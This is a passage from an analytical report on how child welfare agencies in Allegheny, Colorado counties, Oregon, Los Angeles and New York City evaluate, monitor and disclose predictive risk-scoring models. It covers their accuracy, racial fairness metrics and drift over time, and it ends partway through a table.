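The remaining five points come entirely from the difference in scores. That gap is fair if the scores are fair, but comparing families with equal scores cannot show whether they are. If the model overestimates the danger in Black families because the county has watched them more closely, staff can treat families with the same score alike and still investigate too many Black families.

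Erin Dalton, the director of the county's human services department, told StateScoop that such tools help workers make "less biased decisions than gut alone". She conceded that the data have biases. Her claim and the ACLU's criticism can both be true, because a tool can improve on unaided judgment and still be worse than a better-designed tool.

### When a policy change looks like an effect of the model

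In an interrupted time series, the analyst extends the trend from before a change and treats any later departure from it as the effect of the change. This works only if the earlier trend would otherwise have continued and nothing else changed at about the same time.

In Allegheny, the share of referrals that staff screened in was falling before the launch, as the expanded reporting law brought in more calls. The Stanford evaluators found that the tool largely halted the decline, although the average rate was lower after the launch than before it. In a hypothetical example, the rate falls steadily from 48 to 42 percent over the 18 months before a launch and stays at 42 percent for the next 18. The average drops from 45 to 42 percent, so a simple before-and-after comparison suggests that the tool lowered the rate by three points. If the decline had continued without the tool, however, the later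 average would have been 39 percent, which suggests that the tool raised the rate by three points. The estimated effect therefore depends on whether the decline would have continued, which nobody knows.

The other problem is that agencies tend to change several things at once. Allegheny narrowed its rule on home visits when it introduced the tool. The evaluators found that screened-out children aged four to six, who had lost the automatic visit, became slightly more likely to be referred again. Anyone who did not know about the rule change could have concluded that the model scored children of that age poorly.

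A difference-in-differences study compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. This can work well, as with the decline in case openings, where the mandatory investigations showed a change unrelated to the tool. The method fails if something else affects only one of the groups. For example, the rule on home visits applied only to discretionary referrals, so subtracting the trend for mandatory investigations would not remove its effect.

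Screening decisions have no such comparison group, because the county has to investigate every mandatory report. Rittenhouse and colleagues therefore compared the change for Black children with the change for White children, and assumed that nothing else in 2016 affected the two groups differently. They write that, as far as they know, screening did not change in other ways at the time of the launch, but the county's summary of the 2019 evaluation lists several other changes, including the new rules for visits and the screeners' new role. Referrals involving Black children tend to include more young children, so the new visit rules could have affected Black and White children differently. The researchers adjusted for children's ages, but this does not account for a rule that changed how staff treated one age group after the launch.

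The visits could explain part of the result, but I doubt that they explain all of it. The gap narrowed most among the highest scores, where the default applies, and a rule based on age would probably not produce that pattern. An agency can make such questions easier to answer by recording changes in policy, staffing and training in its dated log, and by not introducing them in the same month as a new model.

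### The Larimer County trial

Random assignment avoids most of these problems because a new policy affects both groups equally. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomized trial in a large Colorado county, which Allegheny's 2024 research review identifies as Larimer. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the trial randomly assigned 4,681 children, by household, to have their risk scores available or hidden when a team of about five workers decided whether to investigate. A household kept its assignment if someone reported it again.

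Staff recorded the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it. According to the February 2026 version of the paper, access to the scores reduced hospital admissions for injuries by 21 percent (an earlier version gave 29 percent). An overall index that combines injuries with five other kinds of hospital visits fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is barely significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.046). Children whose hospital records were in the most extreme 1 percent were 60 percent less common in the group with scores, but 1 percent of this sample is only about 47 children.

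Staff investigated about the same share of families in both groups and did not investigate more of the children with high scores, so the benefit did not come from obeying the scores. Grimon and Mills conclude from notes of the team discussions that the score summarized a family's history and left staff more time to consider what was new in the current report. If they are right, an agency that judged its tool only by how often staff agreed with it could miss most of the benefit.

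The trial provides much weaker evidence about race. Staff with access to the tool investigated low-scoring Black children less often, at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. But only about 170 children in the sample, or 3.6 percent, were Black. With about 85 in each arm, chance alone could move the difference in investigation rates by roughly 15 percentage points either way. The racial gap in the index of hospital visits halved, but that result was not statistically significant in the 2026 version. Allegheny's 2023 summary had marked an earlier estimate of the reduction in hospitalization gaps as significant and described "striking alignment" among the three studies.

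### Douglas County: the scores that staff ignored

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar tool in Douglas County, also in Colorado. The researchers analyzed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams discussed 207 referrals, some with access to scores and some without. The county had only recently introduced the tool, and none of the researchers had helped develop it.

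Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored those in between. They had to make a yes-or-no decision, and a middle score did not favor either answer. One worker called a score of 12 "a very neutral number", and another called the middle scores useless. The screen showed the percentage of children at each score who were later placed outside the home, but the workers discussed only the score.

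When a score agreed with workers' views, they accepted it without question. When it disagreed, they usually explained it away, for example by saying that the tool gave too much weight to old reports. Some of these explanations were reasonable, since the tool did not use the current allegation. Others were wrong because workers expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, when the model did not include them.

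The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. They found no significant association between scores and decisions, but with 207 referrals they could have missed a moderate one. Their estimate is compatible with a ten-point increase in the score nearly doubling the odds of an investigation or cutting them by more than half.

When staff saw the score may help explain why Larimer's staff seem to have gained more from their tool than Douglas County's. In Larimer, a worker looked up the score after someone had read the report aloud, and the team then discussed the case. In Douglas County, staff had instructions to make an initial assessment before looking at the score. People who have already made up their minds may look for reasons to dismiss a score that contradicts them. This explanation is a guess, because the counties also differed in training and timing.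 Still, an agency that changes when staff see the score should treat that as a change to the tool and record the date.

### Effects that fade, and effects on removal

Staff may also respond to a tool differently as they get used to it. In a large county in the western United States, the case management system could display scores in morning screening sessions but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this unplanned difference to compare decisions in about 130,000 records, one for each child on each referral, from 2020 to 2023. Access to the scores led staff to screen in fewer low-risk referrals and to assign more families to a less intrusive assessment. It had no such effect on higher-risk referrals, and most of the effect came in the early months. That timing fits the fading gains in the first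 Allegheny evaluation and the rebound that Rittenhouse and colleagues found. A single evaluation soon after launch is therefore a poor guide to a tool's effects five years later.

A score can have a different effect when used at a later stage. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) ran a randomized evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors used the score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and reduced later referrals. The researchers found no evidence that it widened racial gaps.

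A model that predicts removals can look accurate because its scores led to some of those removals. Allegheny reduces this risk by hiding scores from investigators. An agency that shows scores to people who influence removals also needs to judge the model by other outcomes, such as injuries.

In *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, Eiermann (2024) studied risk models used during investigations in 121 counties in eight states. Adopting a model reduced confirmed maltreatment among investigated children by about 1 percent, mostly among low-risk, Black and Hispanic children. The effect could be large in some counties and absent in others, so this small average can't replace a county's own evaluation.

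### Measuring how staff use the scores

An agency that records every score, recommendation and decision can calculate most of the following measures every month.

| Measure | Calculation | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Share of default recommendations that staff reject, by score and race | Staff accept the tool's advice more often for one group |
| Agreement over time | Share of default recommendations that staff follow each month | Growing deference or growing distrust |
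| Switch rate | Share of cases in which staff change their initial decision after seeing the score | Whether the score influences anyone |
| Racial gap at similar scores | Average difference in screen-in rates within each score band | Unequal treatment of families whom the model considers alike |

Overrides of recommendations to investigate should be counted separately from overrides of recommendations to screen out. In Allegheny, a screener needs a supervisor's approval for the first kind of override but not the second, so their rates would probably differ even if staff trusted both kinds of recommendation equally.

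Allegheny's 61 percent agreement for default screen-ins is an average over two years, so it does not show a trend. Chouldechova and colleagues, using earlier data, found that supervisors had overridden only about a quarter of these recommendations. The two figures may not count the same thing, but if they do, staff rejected the tool's advice more often over time. A monthly series with a fixed definition would have shown whether overrides increased.

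An agreement rate alone doesn't show whether staff are using the tool well. If agreement rises from 61 to 90 percent, the model may have improved, or new staff may have stopped questioning it. In the tool's first year, staff caught many of the faulty scores by disagreeing with them. When agreement changes sharply, the agency should check what happened to the families in the disputed cases, including those staff screened out against the tool's advice.

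A screener can also agree with a score without relying on it, for example by investigating a high-scoring family they would have investigated anyway. The switch rate measures influence more directly, but it requires staff to record a decision before they see the score. If Douglas County's experience is a guide, recording that decision could make them less willing to reconsider it. An agency could limit this effect by asking for an initial decision in only a random tenth of cases.

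To measure the racial gap at similar scores, the analyst calculates the difference between the two groups' screen-in rates in each score band and averages the differences. In the earlier example, the gap without the score was 10 points in the upper half and 5 points in the lower half, for an average of 7.5. With the score, the gap was zero. The analyst should keep each band's weight the same every time. Otherwise, the average can change simply because more families have high scores.

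An agency that has changed its model also needs two scores for each referral. It needs the score that staff saw to check whether they followed the tool's advice, and a score from one fixed version of the model to compare similar families across years.

Monthly comparisons of override rates by race will be noisy. With 120 flagged referrals in each group and an override rate of 39 percent, chance alone can produce a difference of about 12 percentage points. With a year of data, that difference falls to between three and four points. An agency could check the monthly numbers for sudden changes, such as after a new training course, and use the yearly numbers to judge fairness.

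These measures can't show what staff would have done without the tool. To keep estimating that, an agency could continue to hide the score in a random tenth of discretionary referrals. With 1,000 such referrals a month, it could estimate the tool's effect on the screen-in rate to within about three percentage points after a year. The estimate for the racial gap would have a margin of error of about six points, twice the size of the effect that Rittenhouse and colleagues found, so the agency would need roughly four years of data to detect a change of that size. If the tool protects children, hiding the score could leave some of them less safe, and the agency would have to weigh that harm against the risk of using a model for years without knowing whether it still helps.

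## Oregon and Los Angeles: fairness checks made at launch and what happens to them later

Allegheny's developers measured how well their model worked for Black and White children but did not adjust its scores by race. Oregon's Department of Human Services (DHS) did adjust for race, setting separate score thresholds for each racial group so that the model's error rates would be similar across groups. Los Angeles County tested its model by race before launch, judged the results acceptable and did not adjust the scores. Both agencies used historical records for this work, and neither appears to have published the same figures for families scored after launch.

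### Oregon's Safety at Screening Tool

A small group of Oregon hotline workers began using the Safety at Screening Tool in December 2018. According to a November 2019 technical report from Oregon DHS, the tool followed Allegheny's design but drew only on the state's own child welfare records. For each child, it predicted the probability of removal within two years if the agency investigated the report, and of a new investigation if it did not. To limit the selective-labels problem, the developers trained the removal model on investigated reports and the other model on screened-out ones. Staff saw two scores from 1 to 4, where 3 and 4 meant a higher-than-average probability.

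The developers kept race among the model's more than 180 variables. They argued that dropping it would not remove its influence, because other fields, such as the number of earlier reports, can act as proxies for race. They preferred to measure racial differences in the model's errors and then reduce them.

Error rate balance compares false positive and false negative rates across racial groups. The false negative rate is the share of cases with the outcome that the model missed, or 1 minus recall. For each type of error, the analyst divides the lower rate by the higher one for every pair of groups. The balance is the lowest of these ratios, and 1 means that all groups have equal rates. Oregon's removal model started at 0.43, and new thresholds for each group raised that to 0.76.

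| Group | False positive rate, before | After | False negative rate, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 15% | 21% | 36% | 29% |
| Hispanic | 19% | 21% | 29% | 27% |
| Native American | 34% | 27% | 24% | 30% |
| White and Asian | 16% | 20% | 34% | 30% |
| All | 17% | 21% | 33% | 29% |

(Oregon labeled the groups with two-letter codes, and "White and Asian" is the likely meaning of one of them.)

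The correction mainly reduced false flags for Native American children, but it raised the false flag rate for Black children from 15 to 21 percent. The original model had missed more of the Black children who later entered foster care, so balancing the errors meant flagging more Black children, including more who would have stayed home. In 2022, news stories about Black families in Pennsylvania reported that Oregon had corrected its tool for racial bias. Readers of those stories would probably have assumed that the correction reduced false flags for Black children.

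Oregon DHS reported that the correction only slightly reduced the removal model's accuracy, from 81 to 79 percent. Accuracy is a poor measure here because only 7 percent of the children entered foster care, so a model that flagged nobody would have been right 93 percent of the time. If scores of 3 and 4 count as flags, the positive predictive value fell from about 23 to 21 percent.

Two researchers at the agency later refined the method for a second tool, which predicted whether a child returning home from foster care would be back in care within a year. Purdy and Glass (2020), in *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness*, describe a search for the thresholds that minimize

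(1 − *w*)(1 − *B*) + *w*Δ

where *B* is the error rate balance and Δ is the share of children whose score changes. The weight *w* runs from 0 to 1 and sets how reluctant the agency is to change scores. At 0 only the balance counts, and at 1 every score stays as it was.

Purdy and Glass chose the weights that gave the best balance, which changed just under 5 percent of scores. A Black child then needed a predicted risk of 38.7 percent to receive the highest score, while a Hispanic, Pacific Islander or Asian child needed 31.3 percent. The balance at that threshold rose from 0.59 to 0.87, but calibration across groups got worse because the same score now meant different risks for different groups. The improvement in balance may be somewhat overstated, since the researchers tested the thresholds on the same records they had used to choose them.

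### Why fairness measures conflict

Oregon could not have avoided this trade-off with a better search. Let *p* be a group's outcome rate. The share of all children whom the model flags correctly is *p* × recall. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, where PPV is the positive predictive value. Dividing the false flags by the share of children without the outcome, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate (FPR):

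FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × recall

Suppose a model has a PPV of 0.40 and a recall of 0.50 for two groups of 1,000 children each. In group A, 100 children have the outcome. The model flags 50 of them and 75 others, so its false positive rate is 75 out of 900, or 8.3 percent. In group B, 200 children have the outcome. The model flags 100 of them and 150 others, so its false positive rate is 150 out of 800, or 18.8 percent.

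The model identifies children with the outcome equally well in both groups, and its flags are equally reliable, but a child without the outcome is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group B as in group A. As long as the outcome rates differ, an agency can equalize all three measures only with a model that makes no false flags or no correct ones. As Purdy and Glass point out, these conflicts also exist when people decide without a model, though they are harder to see.

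### How a correction goes stale

Now suppose group B's outcome rate falls from 20 to 15 percent. The effect on the false positive rate depends on why the outcome rate fell.

| | Outcome rate | Flags per 1,000 | PPV | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 125 | 40% | 50% | 8.3% |
| Group B at launch | 20% | 250 | 40% | 50% | 18.8% |
| Group B, fewer high-risk families | 15% | 188 | 40% | 50% | 13.2% |
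| Group B, fewer removals at every risk level | 15% | 250 | 30% | 50% | 20.6% |

If fewer families are in serious trouble, the model flags fewer of them, PPV and recall stay the same, and the false positive rate drops to 13.2 percent. If the agency instead removes a quarter fewer children at every level of risk, the model still flags the same 250, but more of those flags are false and the rate rises to 20.6 percent. The model itself is unchanged in both cases, yet an analyst who tracked only the gap in false positive rates would report that it had become fairer in one case and less fair in the other.

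A correction makes this harder to manage, because its thresholds are based on the outcome rates in the records used to set them. Suppose the county had raised group B's threshold at launch until the model flagged 149 of every 1,000 children, 82 of them correctly. The false positive rate would have been 8.4 percent, almost the same as group A's. If there were later fewer high-risk families, the rate would fall to 5.9 percent, and the correction would favor group B. If there were instead fewer removals at every risk level, the rate would rise to 10.3 percent, and the correction would be too weak.

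Oregon's thresholds could have become outdated for several reasons. The developers used reports that were at least two years old. The number of investigations rose by about half, from 43 percent of 67,466 reports in 2012 to 51 percent of 85,974 reports in 2018. Between the tool's first use and April 2019, the state also merged its district hotlines into one office in Portland, which hired about 70 percent of its staff from outside child welfare, according to Oregon DHS's *Safety at Screening Research Brief*. The new screeners may well have investigated a different mix of families, which would have affected which children the agency went on to remove.

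### What Oregon planned to check, and why it stopped

Oregon's technical report contains one commitment to continued tracking. The agency would watch whether staff changed how they entered data, in case they began to leave out or add details to get a particular score. This is a sensible check on the inputs, but it can't show whether the error rates are still balanced.

The research brief lists results that the agency expected by December 2019, including fewer investigations of low-scoring children, a smaller racial gap in foster care placements, and fewer screened-out reports leading to a new investigation or placement within two years. Nobody could have confirmed the last of these by the deadline, because even the first children scored in December 2018 would not have had two years of follow-up until December 2020. The agency conceded that the new hotline, the new staff and the tool had all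 started at the same time, so it would be hard to separate their effects.

By the time Oregon dropped the tool at the end of June 2022, about 18 months of scored reports had complete outcomes. That was probably enough to recalculate the error rates at least once, though the estimates for smaller groups would have been rough. The agency does not appear to have published such a calculation. In July 2021, Feathers requested the average scores for each year by race, gender and disability (*Oregon Safety at Screening aggregate data*, 2021). Those averages could have shown whether the groups' scores were moving apart, but checking whether the errors were balanced requires outcomes as well as scores.

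Oregon's explanations for ending the tool are hard to reconcile. In *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases*, Ho and Burke (2022) reported for the Associated Press that officials told staff of the decision in May, after "extensive analysis", and that it was meant to reduce disparities in who gets investigated. Jake Sunderland, a spokesman, said the tool could not work with the state's new screening process, but he would not discuss any disparities behind the change. In Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use* (2022), Sunderland denied that biased results or press coverage were the reason.

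The new process was Structured Decision Making (SDM), a set of standard assessments that staff complete by hand. Sunderland said the agency could not incorporate a score based on aggregate data because SDM relies on information about the particular family. That may have been true of Oregon's hotline form, but Los Angeles uses both kinds of tool, although it runs its model after the hotline decision.

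Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, who had questioned the agency about racial bias, welcomed the decision and criticized the use of "untested algorithms". Oregon had tested its tool by race in more detail than most agencies, but it seems not to have tested it again on the families the tool actually scored. Without seeing the "extensive analysis", outsiders can't tell whether the correction failed, worked, or never came up.

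### The Los Angeles model and its tests by race

Los Angeles County introduced its model in three regional offices in August 2021. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2021) describes the model's purpose as helping supervisors decide which open investigations need more of their attention. The county's Department of Children and Family Services runs the model overnight on investigations that the hotline has screened in. The model marks an investigation for "enhanced support" if it falls in the riskiest 10 percent and involves a child aged ten or younger.

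The caseworker, the supervisor and the assistant regional administrator can see this label but not a number. The label is meant to prompt earlier consultations, meetings with other agencies and referrals to services. Allegheny, by contrast, hides its scores from investigators.

The developers trained the model on referrals from 2016 and 2017 to predict placement in foster care within two years. They used 292 variables and left out race and geography at the request of community members. On the test records, the AUC was 0.830 overall, 0.805 for Black children, 0.824 for Hispanic children and 0.845 for White children. They also compared the groups' PPV and recall at the 10 percent threshold, and a team at Carnegie Mellon University checked the results by race. Their main table omits false positive rates, but readers can calculate them with the formula.

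| Group | Placed within two years | PPV | Recall | False positive rate (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 19.7% | 58.0% | 48.4% | 8.6% |
| Hispanic | 13.3% | 56.2% | 37.2% | 4.4% |
| White | 12.9% | 53.3% | 41.8% | 5.4% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 8.0% | 67.7% | 38.4% | 1.6% |
| All | 13.8% | 56.9% | 40.8% | 4.9% |

Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues concluded that the model was well calibrated for the three largest groups. Their comparison at the threshold was more precisely a test of predictive parity, meaning equal PPV, because a full calibration test would cover the whole range of risk. The three groups' PPVs are fairly close, and flagged Black children were at least as likely as flagged White children to enter foster care.

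The false positive rate, which is the share of children flagged among those who did not enter foster care, was about 1.6 times as high for Black children as for White children and almost twice as high as for Hispanic children. In the formula, the ratio between Black and White children is the product of three factors. The odds of placement, *p*/(1 − *p*), were 1.66 times as high for Black children, their higher recall multiplied the ratio by 1.16, and their higher PPV multiplied it by 0.83. Most of the gap therefore came from the difference in placement rates, and the gap would change if those rates did.

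The test set included only 85 Native American children, too few for the researchers to report separate results. In Oregon, Native American children had the highest false positive rate of any group, both before and after the correction, so a county can't assume that a model works well for a group just because the group is too small to measure.

### What Los Angeles has monitored since launch

Los Angeles planned more monitoring than Oregon. *The Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot* (Los Angeles County DCFS, 2022) describes this monitoring. The research firm Mathematica asked staff how they used the tool, and managers met weekly to resolve problems. A weekly report tracked the number of flagged investigations in each office. Researchers also checked the model's inputs and scores for errors and followed the outcomes of flagged children for 11 months. The county monitored those outcomes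 by race.

Los Angeles County DCFS's September 2024 press release, *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety*, reports that an analysis through December 2023 found no race-based increase in foster care placements and no growth in racial disparities in the pilot offices. The county then adopted the tool permanently. These findings concern the decisions staff made with the tool, which can stay the same while the model's errors change, so they don't show whether a flag is still equally reliable for each group.

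Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2026) report in an addendum to *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* that the county extended the flags to three more offices in June 2025 and to another 12 by April 2026. The nineteenth and last office was due to start in late summer. But the addendum repeats the accuracy results from 2016 and 2017. It also misinterprets the AUC of 0.830 as showing that the model classified 83 percent of cases correctly, when AUC measures only how well the model ranks children by risk.

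The population the model scores has probably changed since then. The county counted more than 42,000 investigations in 2023 and about 30,000 in 2025. If the two counts are comparable, investigations fell by more than a quarter in two years, and the families the county investigates now are unlikely to be a random sample of those it used to investigate.

Los Angeles has unusually good data for a new test. The county scores every investigation, but until June 2025 staff in only three offices could see the flags. In the other offices, the flags could not have led to extra help that prevented a placement or extra scrutiny that caused one. The county could use those offices' investigations from August 2021 to mid-2023 to recalculate the whole table by race, with two full years of outcomes unaffected by the flags. Newer cases will be less suitable as more offices use the tool.

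### A new use for low scores

Since July 2025, Los Angeles has also used the model to identify investigations that it might close early. In this process, called Enhanced Referral Review, staff consider investigations in the lower half of the risk scale that do not need an urgent response and meet several other conditions. For example, the referral must not include an allegation of physical or sexual abuse or name an adult with an earlier confirmed finding of maltreatment. A team then decides whether to go ahead with the investigation or close it, sometimes with a referral to community services.

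In the first five months, the model and the other conditions together flagged 378 of 2,005 investigations in three offices. About 58 percent of the investigations scored in what the county calls the bottom 50 percent. These offices may serve lower-risk families, or scores may have drifted downward since the county set the scale. Checking whether the countywide share is also above 50 percent would help show which explanation is right.

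The launch tests do not establish that using the scores for early closure is fair. The comparisons of PPV and recall covered the top tenth of the scale, and only the AUC covered the rest. The county also needs to know how often a low-scoring child in each group later comes to harm, and whether families who could safely avoid an investigation have the same chance of avoiding it whatever their race. Even with accurate scores, the conditions about past involvement could exclude more Black families from early closure if the county has investigated them more often.

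Low scores also need checking because the model does not use the caller's account. All three offices told the researchers that the model sometimes flagged neglect referrals for early closure when the hotline worker's notes clearly showed that an investigation was needed. These families typically had little history in the records, which kept their scores low. The county had earlier reviewed 40 low-scoring referrals involving Black children, many of them about domestic violence, and had also judged them appropriate for investigation.

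### Choosing a measure when a flag can help or harm

Chor and colleagues' rule is to compare recall when a flag brings help and false positive rates when it brings intrusion. In Los Angeles, which group is worse off depends on whether enhanced support counts as help or intrusion. If it is help, Hispanic children are missing out, because the model flagged only 37 percent of those who later entered foster care, compared with 48 percent of the Black children who did. If it is intrusion, Black families bear the greatest burden, because they have the highest rate of false flags.

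The best argument for using recall as the fairness measure is that a child heading for foster care who is not flagged may get no help, while a family flagged by mistake loses little by accepting a parenting class or a visit from a support worker. A child's chance of getting help should not depend on race. This argument is weaker if the extra attention makes staff more likely to remove children.

A false positive is a family that the model flags but that would have kept its child anyway. An investigation can frighten the family's children and leave a record that raises its next score. The argument for equal false positive rates is that families who have done nothing to warrant an investigation should face the same risk of one, whatever their race. But an agency can also equalize the rates by flagging more families in the groups that had fewer false flags, as Oregon's correction did, and those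 additional families do not benefit.

Equal PPV, or better still equal calibration, matters most when people weigh the score alongside other evidence, because they need the same score to mean the same thing for every child. Under Oregon's thresholds for returning children home, the top score meant a higher minimum risk for a Black child, and a worker who knew this would have had to keep it in mind. Some workers might then have started adjusting for race themselves. The weakness of both measures is that removal, the outcome being predicted, is the agency's own decision. If staff remove Black children in circumstances where they would leave White children at home, a model can predict those removals perfectly and pass the test.

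Oregon chose to balance both kinds of error because an investigation can both protect a child and burden a family, which is reasonable for a hotline. For Los Angeles, the evidence so far favors treating the flag as help. Deaths and near-deaths after flagged investigations were 23 percent lower in the pilot offices than in the others, though the county did not assign offices at random. But a similar use in Northampton County increased foster care placements among the children at highest risk. Los Angeles should therefore give priority to recall but keep monitoring false positives, and reconsider if flagged families begin to have children removed more often than similar families without a flag.

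Whichever measure an agency chooses, it should publish each group's outcome rate, PPV, recall and false positive rate together. Readers can then use the formula to see whether a fairness gap changed because the flags became less reliable or because outcome rates changed. If outcome rates changed, then before adjusting thresholds the agency has to find out whether the change came from families or from its own removal decisions.

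### Comparing the model with a manual tool

Monitoring needs a benchmark, because a decline in performance is not by itself a reason to stop using a model. If PPV falls from 57 to 50 percent, the model may still be much better than whatever would replace it.

In the best-known comparison, the Children's Data Network at the University of Southern California built a trial statewide model for California and compared it with the SDM family risk assessment that caseworkers already used. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarizes the results for the 7 percent of children whom each method rated very high risk.

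| Outcome | Model's top 7% | Manual tool's top 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in foster care | 74.9% | 50.3% |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 33.0% | 12.8% |
| Three more referrals | 29.5% | 12.7% |

Comparing groups of the same size is fair, because any tool can raise its PPV by flagging fewer children. The difference is also large. But the network was testing its own model, and its co-director, Putnam-Hornstein, helped build the models in Allegheny and Los Angeles. The manual tool is meant to classify the risk of future confirmed maltreatment, so foster care placement is not the ideal test of it, although the model also did better on confirmed maltreatment.

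The comparison may also have favored the model. Before comparing the Los Angeles model with the earlier statewide one, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues dropped several of the statewide model's variables as "likely forward-looking", meaning they probably contained information recorded after the prediction date. If those variables were in the model when the network compared it with SDM, the 74.9 percent is too high. The manual ratings also complicate the comparison, because they help caseworkers decide whether to open a case, and a high rating could itself have changed what happened to the child. I expect the model would keep some of its 25-point lead in a cleaner test, but not necessarily all of it.

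Repeating the comparison each year would help an agency interpret drift. If the county starts removing fewer children, PPV should fall for both the model and the manual tool. If only the model's PPV falls, the problem is probably in its inputs or weights. Los Angeles could make this comparison with little extra work because the state already requires the SDM assessments. An agency without a manual tool could use a simple rule, as Chor and colleagues suggest, such as ranking children by their number of earlier referrals. It should also compare errors by race, since the rule may be less fair than the model even if it is nearly as accurate.

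In 2022, Oregon could have applied the old scores and the new SDM assessments to the same reports for a few months, shown staff only the SDM result, and compared the two tools two years later. Instead, it replaced a tool whose error rates were known for four racial groups, and it does not appear to have published the same rates for the new one.

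## New York City and Denmark: what outsiders could learn about models in use

Oregon and Los Angeles have each published their model's errors by race at least once. New York City has used a risk model since 2018 but has not published such figures, so outsiders know the model mainly from short annual disclosures and an internal audit that journalists obtained. In Denmark, researchers obtained the full formula of a model that two municipalities had piloted, but not the data they needed to check its predictions.

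### How New York City picks cases for review

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) carries out about 50,000 investigations a year. Its quality assurance unit can review about 3,000 of them while they are still open, and a model picks which ones. According to NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the model runs on the tenth day of an investigation and estimates each child's chance of being the subject of a confirmed allegation of physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. Each case gets the score of its highest-scoring child, as in Allegheny.

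According to Just Tech, ACS built the model itself with help from consultants at two local universities, so the secrecy, unlike that in Illinois, does not come from a vendor. The model appears as the Severe Harm Predictive Model in a City of New York disclosure for 2021 and as the Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol Tool in the latest one. Readers can tell that these are the same model only from the description and start date.

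The disclosures do not list the model's variables. The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) drew on the agency's internal audit, obtained through a records request. The model described there used 279 variables, including the family's earlier contact with ACS, the number and length of calls about the child, the mother's age, the caretaker's physical and mental health, and the neighborhood.

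If reviewers find gaps in required documentation or practice, they contact the field office and follow up. A senior specialist may also meet with the investigators and direct them to interview more people, refer the family to services, or consult the agency's lawyers or clinical experts. The city emphasizes that neither reviewers nor investigators see the scores. But the unit reviews the highest-scoring cases, so its staff know that every case they review scored near the top.

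ACS does not tell families or their lawyers when the model flags their case. A lawyer at Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, told The Markup that the case files the organization receives show no sign of such a tool being used. Defense lawyers therefore can't collect flagged cases and look for a pattern.

### The age of the training cases

According to the city's March 2026 disclosure, ACS retrained the model in 2025 on closed investigations from 2012 to 2022, partly because changes in policy and practice had caused "data drift". The Markup reported in May 2025 that the model had learned from cases in 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. That describes an earlier version, though Defector repeated it in 2026. NYC Office of Technology & Innovation (2024) lists no update to the model in 2023. If ACS did not retrain it in any other year before 2025, the agency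 used the original version for about seven years, and by the end its training cases were more than ten years old.

The newest training cases are from November 2022, which is about as recent as possible when each outcome takes 24 months to observe. Most cases are much older. If the records are spread evenly over the training period, fewer than a fifth come from its last two years, so the new weights still largely reflect earlier policies.

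ACS trained the model on 815,284 records and tested it on 205,241 from the same years, so the test can't show whether retraining fixed the drift. The disclosure states that no family appears in both the training and test data for two other ACS models, but doesn't state this for this one. The omission may be an oversight in the description, but overlap between training and test data inflated the published accuracy of Allegheny's first model.

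The retrained model also scores cases in CARES, a program that handles a growing share of child protection cases outside the usual investigation track. The disclosure describes the training and test records only as closed investigations, so readers can't tell whether ACS tested the model on CARES cases.

### The agency's account of bias

ACS does not use race as a variable. In an internal audit, it acknowledged that other variables, such as borough and community district, may act as partial proxies for race. The audit, as quoted by Defector, also found "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups", which the agency attributed partly to real differences and partly to biases in the data. ACS spokesperson Marisa Kaufman told The Markup that the agency's audits check whether the model performs similarly for all racial and ethnic groups and makes similar predictions for children with similar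 histories. ACS has not published the results of these checks.

The internal audit found that the model predicted past cases of harm better than ACS's earlier criteria, such as whether the child was under one year old. It also said that predictions about hundreds of cases were "more likely to be incorrect than correct", which means a positive predictive value below 50 percent. That is no reason to reject the model, since severe harm is rare and the agency has to choose 3,000 cases somehow. But the description doesn't show how far below 50 percent the value is, and would fit 45 percent as well as 5 percent.

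Kaufman also said that ACS had not studied how the extra review affects a case, including whether the child is removed, because designing such an experiment was not feasible. That is hard to accept, because ACS could compare outcomes for cases just above and just below the cut-off for review, a standard method called regression discontinuity that requires no change in practice. The unit's capacity decides where the cut-off falls, so the last case it reviews each month has nearly the same predicted risk as the first one it leaves out. With 50 cases on each side every month and an outcome rate of about 10 percent, ACS could estimate the effect of a review to within about 3.4 percentage points after a year and 1.5 points after five.

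Outside auditors have examined the city's procedures more than its models' accuracy. In 2023, state Comptroller Tom DiNapoli's office found evidence that ACS had taken steps against possible bias, according to City & State New York (2023). The same audit concluded that the city had no effective framework for governing AI and found "no rules or guidance on the actual use of AI", as quoted by VICE. In a follow-up dated August 27, 2026, the comptroller found that the city had only partially carried out the three recommendations from 2023. The unfinished work includes monitoring accuracy and bias, according to Smart Cities Dive.

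### What the annual disclosures leave out

New York City law requires agencies to describe each algorithmic tool's purpose and use, its datasets and any vendor's role, according to the city's *Algorithmic Tools Compliance Report*. The 2025 report covers 86 tools, six of them at ACS. It is more useful than its critics suggest because it defines the model's outcome, gives the years and sizes of the training and test sets, and discloses that the model was retrained. But the law does not seem to require agencies to report any measure of performance, and the ACS entries give none.

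A reader would need only four numbers for each year to calculate the main measures.

| Number | In the 2025 disclosure |
|---|---|
| Cases scored | About 50,000 |
| Cases flagged | About 3,000 |
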